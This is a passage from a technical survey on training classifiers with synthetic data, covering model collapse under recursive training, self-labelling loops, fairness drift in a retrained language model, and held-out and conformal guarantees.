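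EDM images produced some of the best results on CIFAR-10. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with crops and flips reached 94.4% accuracy on real images alone, 96.15% with 100,000 EDM images added and 97.5% with a million. Its accuracy fell to 92.6% with a million images from cDCGAN, an older GAN, and stayed near 94.4% with a million from StyleGAN2-ADA, a better GAN. A good enough generator can therefore help even a strong classifier. Kua and Song say that they did not finely tune their generators. Their DDPM has an FID of 11.0 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 3.2 for a tuned version.

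With less real data, the bound becomes less favorable to adding synthetic images, but the images help the classifier more. With a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set, the estimated lower bound on ε for VP-SDE rises almost fourfold, from 0.08 to 0.31, while the threshold for ε rises by a factor of only 2.2. Yet ResNet-18, which lost 0.8 points from VP-SDE images with the full dataset, gains 4.3 with a fifth of it. The classifier trained on 9,000 real images has far more room to improve, and the first two terms of the bound don't capture this.

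### How many synthetic images replace a real one?

Kua and Song's experiments with less real data also allow a direct comparison between adding synthetic data and adding real data. The next table shows the results of doubling a set of 9,000 real CIFAR-10 images in three ways, with the same number of training steps for each doubled set.

| Classifier | 9,000 real | Plus 9,000 VP-SDE | Plus 9,000 by ordinary augmentation | Plus 9,000 real |
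|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.20% | 86.26% | 87.25% | 90.24% |
| ViT | 69.74% | 74.97% | 72.45% | 77.44% |
| Swin-T | 68.63% | 75.71% | 71.46% | 77.34% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 61.04% | 71.01% | 66.85% | 71.04% |

The synthetic images improved ConvNeXt-V2 as much as new real images did, but they improved ResNet-18 only about a third as much as new real images did. The value of a synthetic image therefore depends on the classifier being trained.

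Wang and colleagues estimate such a rate for one network, ResNet-110, by fitting a formula to its accuracy. They trained a new EDM generator on each subset of the real data. For CIFAR-10, the number of synthetic images m that gives the same accuracy as r additional real ones is

m/n ≈ 0.88^(n/5,000) · (2.53^(r/n) − 1)

For a classifier trained on 5,000 real images, adding 5,000 more helps about as much as adding 6,700 synthetic ones, and adding 10,000 more helps about as much as adding 23,800. The number of synthetic images needed per real one rises from 1.3 to 2.4 because each further synthetic image helps less. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned from outside data, helped less here, and it took about 16,100 of them to match the first 5,000 real images.

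The formula also implies that synthetic images become more useful as n grows, presumably because the generator improves. With 6,000 real images, the BloodMNIST version implies that about 3,300 synthetic images would help as much as 6,000 more real ones. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that matching real images always takes a larger number of synthetic ones. The formula is a rough summary of one set of experiments and shouldn't be treated as a rule for planning data collection.

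### Retrieved real images

Synthetic images can add information about P when the generator has learned from outside data, but anyone with access to that data could also train on it directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which learned from LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. One training set contained images that Stable Diffusion generated for each class, and the other contained LAION-2B images whose captions or content matched the class names. Geng and colleagues filtered both sets in the same way and used each to fine-tune a CLIP model that had also learned from LAION-2B.

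On aircraft models, 139,000 synthetic images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved real images raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved images matched or beat synthetic ones on all five datasets. On ImageNet, synthetic images sometimes lowered accuracy where retrieved ones raised it. Neither using more synthetic images than retrieved ones nor mixing the two closed the gap. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to blurring and similar artefacts, and part to errors in details, such as the features that distinguish one type of aircraft from another.

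Nguyen and colleagues later obtained a larger few-shot gain on aircraft by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on real images, but they compared it with other ways of using synthetic data and not with retrieval, so their results don't address this criticism. Retrieval isn't always possible, because the outside collection may be private or too large to download. It may also contain few relevant images, as with blood cells. When Wang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3 for specific types of blood cell, the images looked little like the real ones, so in that case the outside data was of little use for either retrieval or generation.

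## What happens when synthetic data is reused over several rounds?

In the experiments described so far, a classifier trained on the output of a generative model that had learned from real data. In recursive training, each model's output also becomes training data for the next model. Some organisations do this deliberately. For example, content-moderation teams that are short of labels often train a new classifier on an older one's decisions, treating them as correct. It also happens by accident. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that used a detector to estimate the share of machine-written posts on Medium and Quora. The estimate rose from about 2% in early 2022 to 37–39% in October 2024. The paper also cites a study in which 33–46% of crowd workers hired to write summaries themselves pasted in a language model's output instead.

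The loop has three common versions, and each starts by fitting a model to n real examples:

- With replacement, each later model trains only on the output of the model before it.
- With fresh data, each later model trains on a mixture of new real examples and the previous model's output, with a synthetic share of c.
- With accumulation, nobody discards anything, so each model trains on the original real examples and the output of every earlier model.

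### How the mismatch compounds

Let G_t be the distribution of the t-th model's output and ε_t its total variation distance from P. In the loop with fresh data, model t trains on a mixture whose distance from P is c·ε_(t−1). Suppose that fitting a model always gives a distribution within η of the one it was fitted to. By the triangle inequality,

ε_t ≤ c·ε_(t−1) + η

The first model trains on real data alone, so ε_1 ≤ η. Applying the inequality repeatedly bounds the error in later rounds by η·(1 + c + c² + …), which stays below η/(1 − c). Fresh real data dilutes the old errors in every round, so their contribution to the bound shrinks by a factor of c while each round adds at most η.

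With replacement, c is 1, so errors from earlier rounds don't shrink and the bound grows by η every round. With accumulation, model t trains on t batches of equal size, one of which is real. The same argument gives ε_t ≤ η·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), which grows without limit but only as fast as the logarithm of t. The table gives the bounds for η = 0.02.

| Loop | 1st model | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
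|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data, c = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fresh data, c = 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accumulation | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | None below 1 |
| Replacement | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | None below 1 |

The risk-transfer inequality implies that a classifier trained on the same kind of mixture has an excess risk of at most 2c·ε_t plus the statistical term. In the long run, the 2c·ε_t term is 0.04 at c = 0.5 and 0.36 at c = 0.9.

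These figures assume that η is the same in every round. It could rise if later rounds use fewer examples, or if a mixture of real data and several generations of synthetic data is harder to fit than real data alone. The bound also assumes that all errors go in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel. The bound is useful only if η is small. Detector results suggest that ε is above 0.5 for many recent image generators after a single fitting, and at η = 0.5 the cap for a half-synthetic loop is 1.

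### Replacement and accumulation

Research on the subject grew quickly with studies of the replacement loop. Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse", and their 2024 paper is the usual reference. Barzilai and Shamir note in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) that even a simple Gaussian model deteriorates severely in this loop.

For example, suppose that half of all papayas are soft, 40% are firm and 10% are overripe, and that the generative model only reproduces the proportions among 100 training papayas. Chance alone moves the overripe share by about three percentage points in the first round. The second model copies the new proportions and adds its own chance error, as does each later model. If a sample happens to contain no overripe papayas, later models never produce any. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the end state, in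 which the model produces a single outcome. The probability that a given outcome is the one that survives equals its initial share, so the model ends up producing only soft papayas with probability 0.5, only firm ones with probability 0.4 and only overripe ones with probability 0.1. Whichever kind survives, ε is at least 0.5.

With 100 papayas per round, the chance that two papayas from the model are of different kinds falls by an average of 1% a round, so it halves about every 69 rounds. With 1,000 papayas per round, halving takes ten times as long. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) summarises an analysis that treats the model's parameters as a random walk. Each round adds a step whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples. If that number is fixed, the total variance grows without limit. The total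 stays finite only if the number of examples per round grows faster than the number of rounds.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that accumulating data avoids collapse. Barzilai and Shamir worked out when this is true for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. In their loop, each model generates n examples, which join the pool, and the next model trains on everything. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance after T rounds is at most

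ε_T ≤ C · √(log(4d/δ)/n)

where d is the number of parameters and C depends on how smooth the model is. T does not appear, although the real share of the pool is only 1/T. The theorem requires n to grow with T, but only as a power of its logarithm.

The bound is better than the one in the table because it accounts for random errors cancelling. When the pool holds t batches, a new batch moves the parameters by only about 1/t of its sampling error. These errors average to zero, so their variances add rather than their sizes. Each variance shrinks roughly as 1/t², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

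The result depends on the smoothness assumptions, which limit how much the distribution can change when the parameters change slightly. Barzilai and Shamir show this with a model family that learns well from real data but can collapse in the second round. The real data is uniform between 0 and 1. The family can also place some probability on values between 2 and 3, partly as a spike that becomes extremely narrow as this probability grows. The first model fits almost perfectly but gives that region a probability of roughly 1/(4n), so about one time in five, at least one of its n synthetic examples lands there. A narrow spike at that example increases the likelihood so much that the second model, fit by maximum likelihood, moves a large amount of probability to the spike. In another construction, the number of rounds before collapse can grow arbitrarily slowly with n, for example as log log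 n.

Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. Their theorem also assumes that the real distribution belongs to the model family, so it does not cover permanent differences between the two, such as a generator that cannot draw hands.

### Where a diffusion model ends up

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, calculate where the loop with fresh data leads if the only error comes from stopping the sampler slightly early. The sampler has to stop at a time t₀ > 0 because the score becomes unstable when almost no noise remains. Its output therefore follows the training distribution with every value pulled slightly towards zero and a little Gaussian noise added. The next model learns this blurred distribution and blurs it again.

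They prove that the loop converges to a single distribution, which is a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of P. A share (1 − c)·c^(k−1) of it has gone through k rounds of blurring, so the average is 1/(1 − c) rounds, or ten rounds at c = 0.9. This is the same factor as in the cap η/(1 − c). In this idealised case we can also prove that η is constant. Blurring two distributions in the same way cannot increase the total variation distance between them, so each round adds at most the distance between P and its own blurred copy. (Khelifa and colleagues assume a smooth density, without which that distance can be 1.)

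Fine structure disappears first, while broad features such as the mean and overall spread disappear last. For example, if a distribution has two peaks at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.5, and t₀ = 0.1, the formula of Khelifa and colleagues implies that the peaks survive five rounds of blurring and merge in the sixth. Only 3% of the limiting distribution has gone through more than five rounds at c = 0.5, compared with 59% at c = 0.9. With t₀ = 0.001, the peaks would survive 559 rounds, and early stopping would do almost no harm even at c = 0.9.

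Khelifa and colleagues show that the loop stays within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the ideal limit when score and discretisation errors are added. They also prove that the compounding from early stopping disappears if t₀ shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

### A classifier that labels its own training data

None of these results is about classifiers. Xie and Hu observe that researchers have studied model collapse mainly in generative models. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) brought the problem into classification theory in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. They assume nobody can tell which examples are synthetic, and they study ERM, the simplest learning method.

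They start with an easier problem, which is to estimate an average. In every round after the first, the learner receives a batch in which a share 1 − c of the data is natural and has the true mean. The remaining share c is centred on the learner's own previous estimate. The learner's estimate is the plain average of all batches so far. If one batch's average has variance V, the variance after t rounds follows exactly from

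V_t = ((t − 1 + c)/t)² · V_(t−1) + V/t²

If all the data is natural, V_t is V/t. If all the data after the first batch is synthetic, V_t is V·(1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t²), which rises towards π²/6 times V. The standard error therefore rises towards a value about 28% higher than after the first batch, so using only that batch would give a more precise estimate.

Between these extremes, the behaviour changes at c = 1/2. Below it, the variance falls as 1/t, as it would with natural data. Above it, the variance falls only as t^(−2(1−c)). To halve it takes twice as many rounds when c is below one half, four times as many at c = 0.75 and 32 times as many at c = 0.9. (At exactly one half, the recursion gives an extra factor of log t, which the theorem of Amin and colleagues omits.)

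The learner can avoid much of this loss if it knows c. It can subtract c times the previous estimate from each new batch's average and divide the result by 1 − c, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true mean with independent noise in every round. Averaging these corrected values over t rounds gives a variance of V/((1 − c)²·t), so the variance again shrinks at rate 1/t for every c below 1.

For classification, Amin and colleagues assume that some classifier f* in F labels every input correctly. Round 0 supplies n real examples with true labels. Each later round supplies n new real inputs, and each label comes from the previous classifier with probability c and from f* otherwise. Each round then trains a classifier by ERM on all the examples so far. Because the inputs are real, the total variation distance between P and the distribution of synthetic examples is the previous classifier's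 error rate.

### Why ERM stalls when most labels are synthetic

Suppose the previous classifier makes some mistakes and the next round has unlimited data. At every input where the previous classifier is wrong, a share c of the training labels is wrong. If c is below one half, the true label is in the majority everywhere, so f* has the lowest training error and ERM returns it. If c is above one half, the previous classifier has the lowest training error, so ERM returns that classifier again.

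The excess-risk bound has the same turning point. With a new mixture in each round, ERM's error is at most 2c times the previous classifier's error, plus a statistical term, so the inherited error shrinks from round to round if c is below 1/2. A generative model that imitates the mixture inherits only a fraction c of the old error, so its bound converges for any c below 1. A classifier has to choose one label for each input, so if most labels for an input are wrong, it inherits the whole error.

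Amin and colleagues prove that, with finite data, ERM can stall even for single-threshold rules. Suppose that firm papayas are not tasty, soft ones are tasty, and half-soft ones, which make up 1/n of the total, are also tasty. A first sample of n papayas may contain no half-soft ones. A threshold on either side of them would then fit the sample, and in the proof ERM picks one that labels them not tasty.

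From then on, each new half-soft papaya gets the wrong label "not tasty" with probability c and the right one otherwise. ERM keeps making the mistake as long as the pool has more wrong labels than right ones. The number of wrong labels minus the number of right ones is a random walk that starts at zero and goes up by one with probability c and down by one with probability 1 − c.

Amin and colleagues prove that the walk can stay positive forever if c exceeds one half, and we can calculate the probability exactly. The first step must go up, which has probability c. From one, a walk with an upward drift ever returns to zero with probability (1 − c)/c. The probability that it goes up and never returns is therefore

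c · (1 − (1 − c)/c) = 2c − 1

They prove that the expected error never falls below (2c − 1)/(8n) in the long run. At c = 0.75 and n = 100, this bound is about 0.0006.

That number looks small partly because it is an average over runs. With n = 100, the first sample contains no half-soft papaya in 37% of runs, and the mistake then becomes permanent at least half of the time. So in at least 18% of runs, the classifier stays wrong about every half-soft papaya, which gives it an error of 1%. The theorem's factor of 1/8 is a worst case for very small n, and the average error here is at least 0.0018.

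The loop wastes real data without making the classifier much worse than it was at the start. After 20 further rounds at c = 0.75, the learner has received about 600 examples with true labels. There is only a 0.2% probability that none of them was a half-soft papaya, but the learner can't pick them out. The error in a failed run is 1/n, so a larger first sample also reduces the damage. The result would matter most for rare cases with serious consequences, such as an uncommon type of skin lesion that the first classifier got wrong.

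### Two algorithms that still converge

Amin and colleagues give two algorithms whose error falls to zero for any hypothesis class of finite VC dimension and any c below 1. Neither is designed to limit computation, and both require the learner to have some control over, or knowledge of, the classifier that supplies the synthetic labels.

The simpler method occasionally deploys a classifier that labels inputs at random. In the following round, each label is correct with probability 1 − c/2, because half of the random labels are correct. This is 62.5% at c = 0.75 and 55% at c = 0.9. Correct labels are therefore in the majority at every input, and ERM converges when trained only on data from these rounds. The learner has to remember which rounds they were but doesn't need to know c.

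The algorithm has serious drawbacks, because it gives users random predictions in some rounds and discards nearly all of the data. With n = 100 examples per round, it deploys the random classifier in about 20 of the first 10,000 rounds, so it learns from about 2,000 of a million examples. Its error falls roughly as t^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds.

The better algorithm uses the data from every round. It compares each new label with what the previous classifier would have predicted for that input. If they differ, the label cannot have come from the previous classifier, so it must be true and the previous classifier must be wrong on that input. If they agree, the label could have come from either source, and the algorithm treats the input as unlabelled. For example, if the previous classifier predicts "not tasty" for half-soft papayas that are in fact tasty, about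 25 of 100 would be labelled "tasty" at c = 0.75. ERM would follow the majority label, while this algorithm would treat each "tasty" label as proof that the previous classifier is wrong.

Finding the region where the previous classifier errs is then a known problem called learning from positive and unlabelled examples. After learning that region, the algorithm reverses the old predictions inside it. The error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

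This algorithm needs an exact copy of the previous classifier and the value of c. It uses c to decide how long to use each classifier before updating it, since labels that prove the classifier wrong become rarer as it improves. With an error of 1% and c = 0.75, only one label in 400 contradicts the classifier. Amin and colleagues suggest estimating c by deploying a classifier that always gives one label for a round, then one that always gives the other. The number of labels that contradict the classifier over those two rounds should total about (1 − c)·n.

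The algorithm also requires every true label to be correct. If people mislabel even a few percent of the papayas, a contradiction no longer proves anything. Amin and colleagues leave the case of imperfect labels open. Synthetic labels may also come from several models owned by other organisations, and then nobody has the copy that the algorithm needs.

### When an adversary replays old labels

Dmitriev and colleagues have an adversary, rather than chance, choose the examples. In each round, the learner announces a classifier. The adversary then presents an input with either its true label or the label that one of the learner's earlier classifiers would give it, without revealing which. An error counts as a mistake only when the label shown is the true one.

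Even threshold rules become much harder to learn. If papayas have a softness score from 1 to 1,000 and are tasty above some unknown score, a learner who always receives true labels can find the threshold with about ten mistakes by halving the range each time. An adversary that can replay the learner's earlier predictions as labels can force any learner to make at least about 500 mistakes. Halving fails because it can lead the learner to call the same papaya "tasty" in one round and "not tasty" in another. Either label could then be a replay, so neither carries any information.

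The best strategy is therefore to start by calling every papaya "not tasty" and to change the rule only when a papaya it calls "not tasty" arrives with the label "tasty". No earlier rule called that papaya tasty, so the label must be true. The learner then lowers the threshold just enough to include it. If the inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution instead of chosen by the adversary, this strategy makes only about log T mistakes in T rounds.

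For a general hypothesis class F, Dmitriev and colleagues define the extended threshold dimension, which equals the number of mistakes the best learner makes against the strongest adversary. They also show that a learner restricted to classifiers in F can succeed only if F is, up to some transformations, closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two of its positive regions is also the positive region of a classifier in F. Rectangles in the colour-softness plane have this property because the overlap of two rectangles is also a rectangle. For classes without it, the restricted learner's mistakes grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

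The learner can learn only from labels that could not have come from its own past predictions, as with the better algorithm of Amin and colleagues. The adversary is much stronger than ordinary contamination, so the result for random inputs is closer to what happens in practice.

### Image classifiers over several rounds

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, ran a loop with real data in every round. They trained a generative model, added its images to the original dataset, trained classifiers on the result, and then trained a new generative model on the enlarged dataset. They filtered out poor synthetic images and, to limit the dataset's size, kept those from at most three rounds. They ran the loop for ten rounds with GANs on coloured MNIST digits and on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups. They ran it for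 four rounds with a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes in which the object can often be identified from the background.

On the coloured digits, most classifiers became more accurate over the rounds. On the CIFAR images, accuracy fell, by up to 20% for LeNet, a small early network. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet lost accuracy faster than those trained from scratch. On Hard ImageNet, accuracy mostly declined, although smaller networks improved for two rounds and then held steady.

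Changes in bias did not track changes in accuracy. For classifiers trained from scratch on the CIFAR images, overall accuracy fell, but so did the differences in accuracy between subgroups of the same class. Smaller differences are not necessarily an improvement, because they can result from a classifier getting worse on the subgroups it had handled well. On Hard ImageNet, all the classifiers came to rely less on the background. With pretrained weights on the CIFAR images, more of the classifiers became both less accurate and more biased.

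The GANs were poor, with FIDs above 200 on the CIFAR images in every round, so the results are weak evidence of how modern generators would perform. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar decline in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. Some continual learning methods generate examples of the old tasks instead of storing real ones. As these examples were reused, they differed more and more from the real data and the classifier collapsed, even with state-of-the-art methods.

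### A language model that trains on its own biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained one small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, over five rounds. They first trained it on 27,752 short biographies written by people, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies, was trained on them, and generated the next set. In the recursive version, training continued from the latest model. In the iterative version, each round restarted from the same earlier model, so only the data carried over. The biographies were either continuations of the first 30 tokens of a real one ("seeded"), which made about half of the text synthetic, or entirely new texts generated from prompts with three real examples ("few-shot").

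To test classification, Proskurina and colleagues gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap is the typical difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy on biographies of men and of women in the same profession. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. As a control, they repeatedly trained the model on the same human-written biographies.

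The table compares the runs after four rounds beyond the first round on human text.

| Training data after the first round | Accuracy | Gender gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round only) | 80.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Human text again (control) | 74.3% | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Seeded, recursive | 81.9% | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Few-shot, recursive | 76.5% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| Seeded, iterative | 78.5% | 18.3 | 39.3% |
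| Few-shot, iterative | 83.4% | 19.7 | 39.4% |

The losses in accuracy and general knowledge are poor evidence of model collapse, because they also occurred in the control. Repeated training on a small, narrow collection of texts seems to be enough to cause them. Only few-shot recursive training did clearly worse than the control on MMLU, and a round later its score had fallen to 24.6%, which is no better than guessing.

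The gender gap appears to come from the synthetic text. It stayed between 11 and 13 in the control, and in all 20 rounds of synthetic training it was larger than in any control round. When the alternative was "paralegal", the model initially recognised male attorneys 20 points more often than female ones, and after five rounds of seeded recursive training the difference was 49 points. For nurses, a nine-point difference in favour of women grew to 43.

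Results for single professions are noisy. For fashion models, the difference went from 21 points in favour of women to 24 in favour of men in one round. The experiment also covers only one small model and one dataset. Still, average accuracy in the seeded recursive run was higher after four rounds than at the start, and it did not reveal that errors were shifting onto women in some professions and men in others. Perplexity on the training text, which measures how surprising the text is to the model, was just as misleading. It fell from 16.1 to 10.6 because Proskurina and colleagues calculated it on each round's own synthetic text, which became easier to predict.

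### Does a collapsing generator mean a worse classifier?

A growing ε permits a loss but does not cause one, and experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how loosely the two can be connected. On the CIFAR images, the generator's FID improved from 249 to 223 over ten rounds while the classifiers got worse. On coloured digits with uneven colours, the FID worsened from 109 to 117 while accuracy improved. FID is a crude measure, and these changes are small for generators of such low quality, but in both cases FID and classifier performance moved in opposite directions.

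The blurring studied by Khelifa and colleagues can collapse a generator without harming the classifier. Suppose that two equally common classes are Gaussians with means −1 and 1 and the same spread, and that the generator keeps its labels correct. Each round of blurring moves both means towards zero. After enough rounds the two classes overlap almost completely, but the best boundary is still at zero, so a classifier trained on plenty of this data would label real inputs as accurately as before. The same blurring does harm the classifier if the means are instead 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1, because the best boundary is then at 2 and the learned boundary moves towards zero along with the means. After ten rounds of replacement with t₀ = 0.1, the blurred classes have means of about 0.6 and 1.8, the learned boundary is at 1.2, and the error on real data has risen from 16% to 23%.

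Generators also lose rare kinds of input, as when the overripe papayas disappear from the loop. In these cases, the generator's collapse is a better predictor of classifier error. The loss would show up in diversity measures that count each kind separately, but an average over all outputs may hardly change.

A classifier can also stall when there is no generator that could collapse. In the loop studied by Amin and colleagues, every input is real in every round, so testing the inputs alone would reveal no problem. The errors are in the labels of a few rare inputs, and most of those labels come from the classifier's own earlier mistakes.

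## Can real data restore the guarantee?

Real data can restore a guarantee through a held-out test, which works even for a classifier that learned only from synthetic data. With n real examples kept out of training, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured error is off by more than t to 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for t gives the margin of error

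t = √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 real examples and 4.3 points with 1,000. These margins are wide enough to cover the noisiest case, an error rate near one half. For an accurate classifier, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter interval. For example, 500 mistakes in 10,000 examples give a 95% interval less than one point wide.

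The margin applies to the average error over P. If a rare class makes up 1% of the real distribution, 10,000 held-out examples include about 100 from that class, so the margin for that class's error is about 14 points. Only more examples of the rare class would reduce that margin.

People usually test several classifiers and keep the best, so its measured error tends to be lower than its true error. If all K classifiers are fixed before the test, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with a failure probability of δ/K. The margin becomes √(log(2K/δ)/(2n)), which is about 5.5 points for the best of ten classifiers on 1,000 examples. The margin grows slowly with K, so testing 50 combinations of prompt, guidance scale and synthetic share on 10,000 real examples still gives a margin of only 1.9 points.

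The same calculation gives a safe way to decide whether to use synthetic data. The method is to train one classifier on the real data alone and another on the mixture, test both on 10,000 held-out examples, and keep the one with the lower error. With 95% confidence, both measured errors are within 1.5 points of the true ones, so the chosen classifier's true error is at most 3 points higher than that of the classifier trained on real data alone. Any training-time bound on the real-data classifier's error therefore also applies to the chosen classifier, with 3 points added. The drawback is that neither classifier can train on the held-out examples.

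### What breaks the held-out guarantee

The derivation fails if the test examples influenced the classifier. With synthetic data, this can happen even if nobody puts a test example into the training set, because the generative model may have been trained on the test examples. If someone fits a generator to a whole dataset before splitting off a test set, some of the synthetic training examples may be near-copies of test examples. If 30% of the test examples have near-copies in the training set and the classifier gets all of them right, its measured error will be about 14% when its true error is 20%. Splitting the data before fitting the generator prevents this. If the generator was pretrained on web images, it is hard to rule out that they included a public benchmark's test images, so newly collected test examples are safer.

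The formula for K classifiers assumes that all of them existed before the test, but in practice people look at the scores, change something and test again. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) handles this by revealing only whether a new candidate replaces the current one, and by dividing the allowed failure probability among all the sequences of decisions that could occur. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every candidate that any sequence could lead to gives a rough estimate of the margin. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can lead to about a million candidates, which gives a margin of 3.0 points on 10,000 examples. After 100 decisions, the margin is 6.0 points. Exact scores reveal more than yes-or-no decisions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that in some cases the required test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria a leaderboard tracks.

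So far, reuse has done less harm in practice than this theory allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes new test sets that researchers built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images followed a slightly different distribution. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones.

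These drops also show how much a change in the real distribution can matter, since they were much larger than the 1.4-point margin even though the researchers had carefully tried to reproduce a distribution. A held-out guarantee covers the distribution that supplied the test examples. If P later moves by a total variation distance of 0.1, the error can rise by up to 10 points.

### Conformal prediction

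A held-out test measures how often a classifier is wrong but does not make it wrong less often. Conformal prediction uses held-out real examples to turn any classifier into one that returns a set of labels, and the set contains the true label at a promised rate, such as 90%. In the common version, split conformal prediction, the steps are:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the label.
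2. Compute the score of the true label for each of n real calibration examples, which played no part in training.
3. For a target of 1 − α, take as the threshold the score of rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most the threshold.

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has 99 calibration images and a coverage target of 90%. The threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set for a new image contains every lesion type to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.3.

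The guarantee holds because the 99 calibration images and the new one all come from P, so the new image's true-label score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. With probability 90%, it is among the 90 smallest and the set contains the true label. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A classifier trained on poor synthetic data still meets the target, but it gives true labels high scores, so the threshold rises and the sets grow.

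With too few calibration examples, the rank in step 3 exceeds n and the set has to contain every label. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 real examples. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. With exactly 19 examples, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores, and coverage on new inputs is below 90% for about one calibration set in seven.

Coverage is an average over inputs too, so a 95% target allows the method to miss every overripe papaya if they make up 5% of the total. Calibrating each class separately fixes this but needs at least 19 real examples per class. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee exact coverage at every input from a finite sample. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) suggests using synthetic labels to learn how the threshold should vary from input to input, then using a separate real sample to secure the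 average guarantee. On eight regression benchmarks, this gave more even coverage and smaller prediction sets.

### Calibrating on synthetic data

If real labels are scarce, the threshold can be calibrated on synthetic examples instead. It then gives the right coverage for new synthetic examples, but coverage on real inputs can fall short of the target by up to the total variation distance between the real and synthetic score distributions. This is because the probability that a score falls below any fixed threshold differs between the two distributions by at most that distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that this bound on the shortfall holds for any change of distribution after calibration.

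The distance between the scores cannot exceed ε and may be much smaller, because a score ignores everything about an image that does not affect the classifier's probabilities. The distance can also be close to 1. For example, the network trained on Qwen-Image pictures was almost perfect on new synthetic pictures, but if we used those pictures to decide that its top label alone was a good enough set, coverage on real photographs would be only 9.9%.

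Real calibration data can fail to restore the guarantee if it comes from a different source than the test data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) calibrated five models of chronic kidney disease to a 90% coverage target. Four met the target on test patients from the same dataset. On patients from another dataset, the coverage of all five fell to between 21% and 25%.

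### Moving real scores onto the synthetic scale

Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, combine a few real calibration examples with many synthetic ones. Their method, SPI, has n real and m synthetic scores. For a new input and a candidate label, it works as follows:

1. Compute the candidate's score and its rank among the real scores.
2. Work out where a score of that rank would fall among the synthetic scores if real and synthetic scores followed the same distribution. This gives a window of synthetic scores, which would contain the real score with probability at least 1 − β.
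3. If the candidate's score lies inside the window, replace it with the nearest synthetic score below it. If it lies outside, replace it with the nearer end of the window.
4. Include the label if the replacement is at most the threshold that conformal prediction would compute from the synthetic scores.

The windows depend only on n, m, β and the rank, so they can be computed without knowing P or G. With 15 real scores, 1,000 synthetic scores and β = 0.4, the window for a candidate that scores higher than all the real examples runs from about the 905th to the 987th synthetic score.

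Bashari and colleagues show that SPI is equivalent to using a single threshold. This is the synthetic threshold, moved if necessary into a range between two of the real scores. For a 95% target with the numbers above, the range starts at the largest of the 15 real scores and has no upper end, so SPI uses the synthetic threshold or the largest real score, whichever is higher.

A new real score exceeds all 15 calibration scores with probability 1/16, so using the largest of them as the threshold guarantees 93.75% coverage. SPI's threshold is never lower than that, so its coverage is at least 93.75% however bad the synthetic data is. This bound holds even if someone picked the synthetic examples by comparing them with the real calibration examples, though that kind of selection would invalidate an ordinary calibration.

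The other bound applies when the two kinds of score are close. Let ε_s be the total variation distance between a real and a synthetic score of the same rank, averaged over the ranks from 1 to n + 1. The coverage then satisfies

1 − α − β − ε_s ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + β + ε_s + 1/(m + 1)

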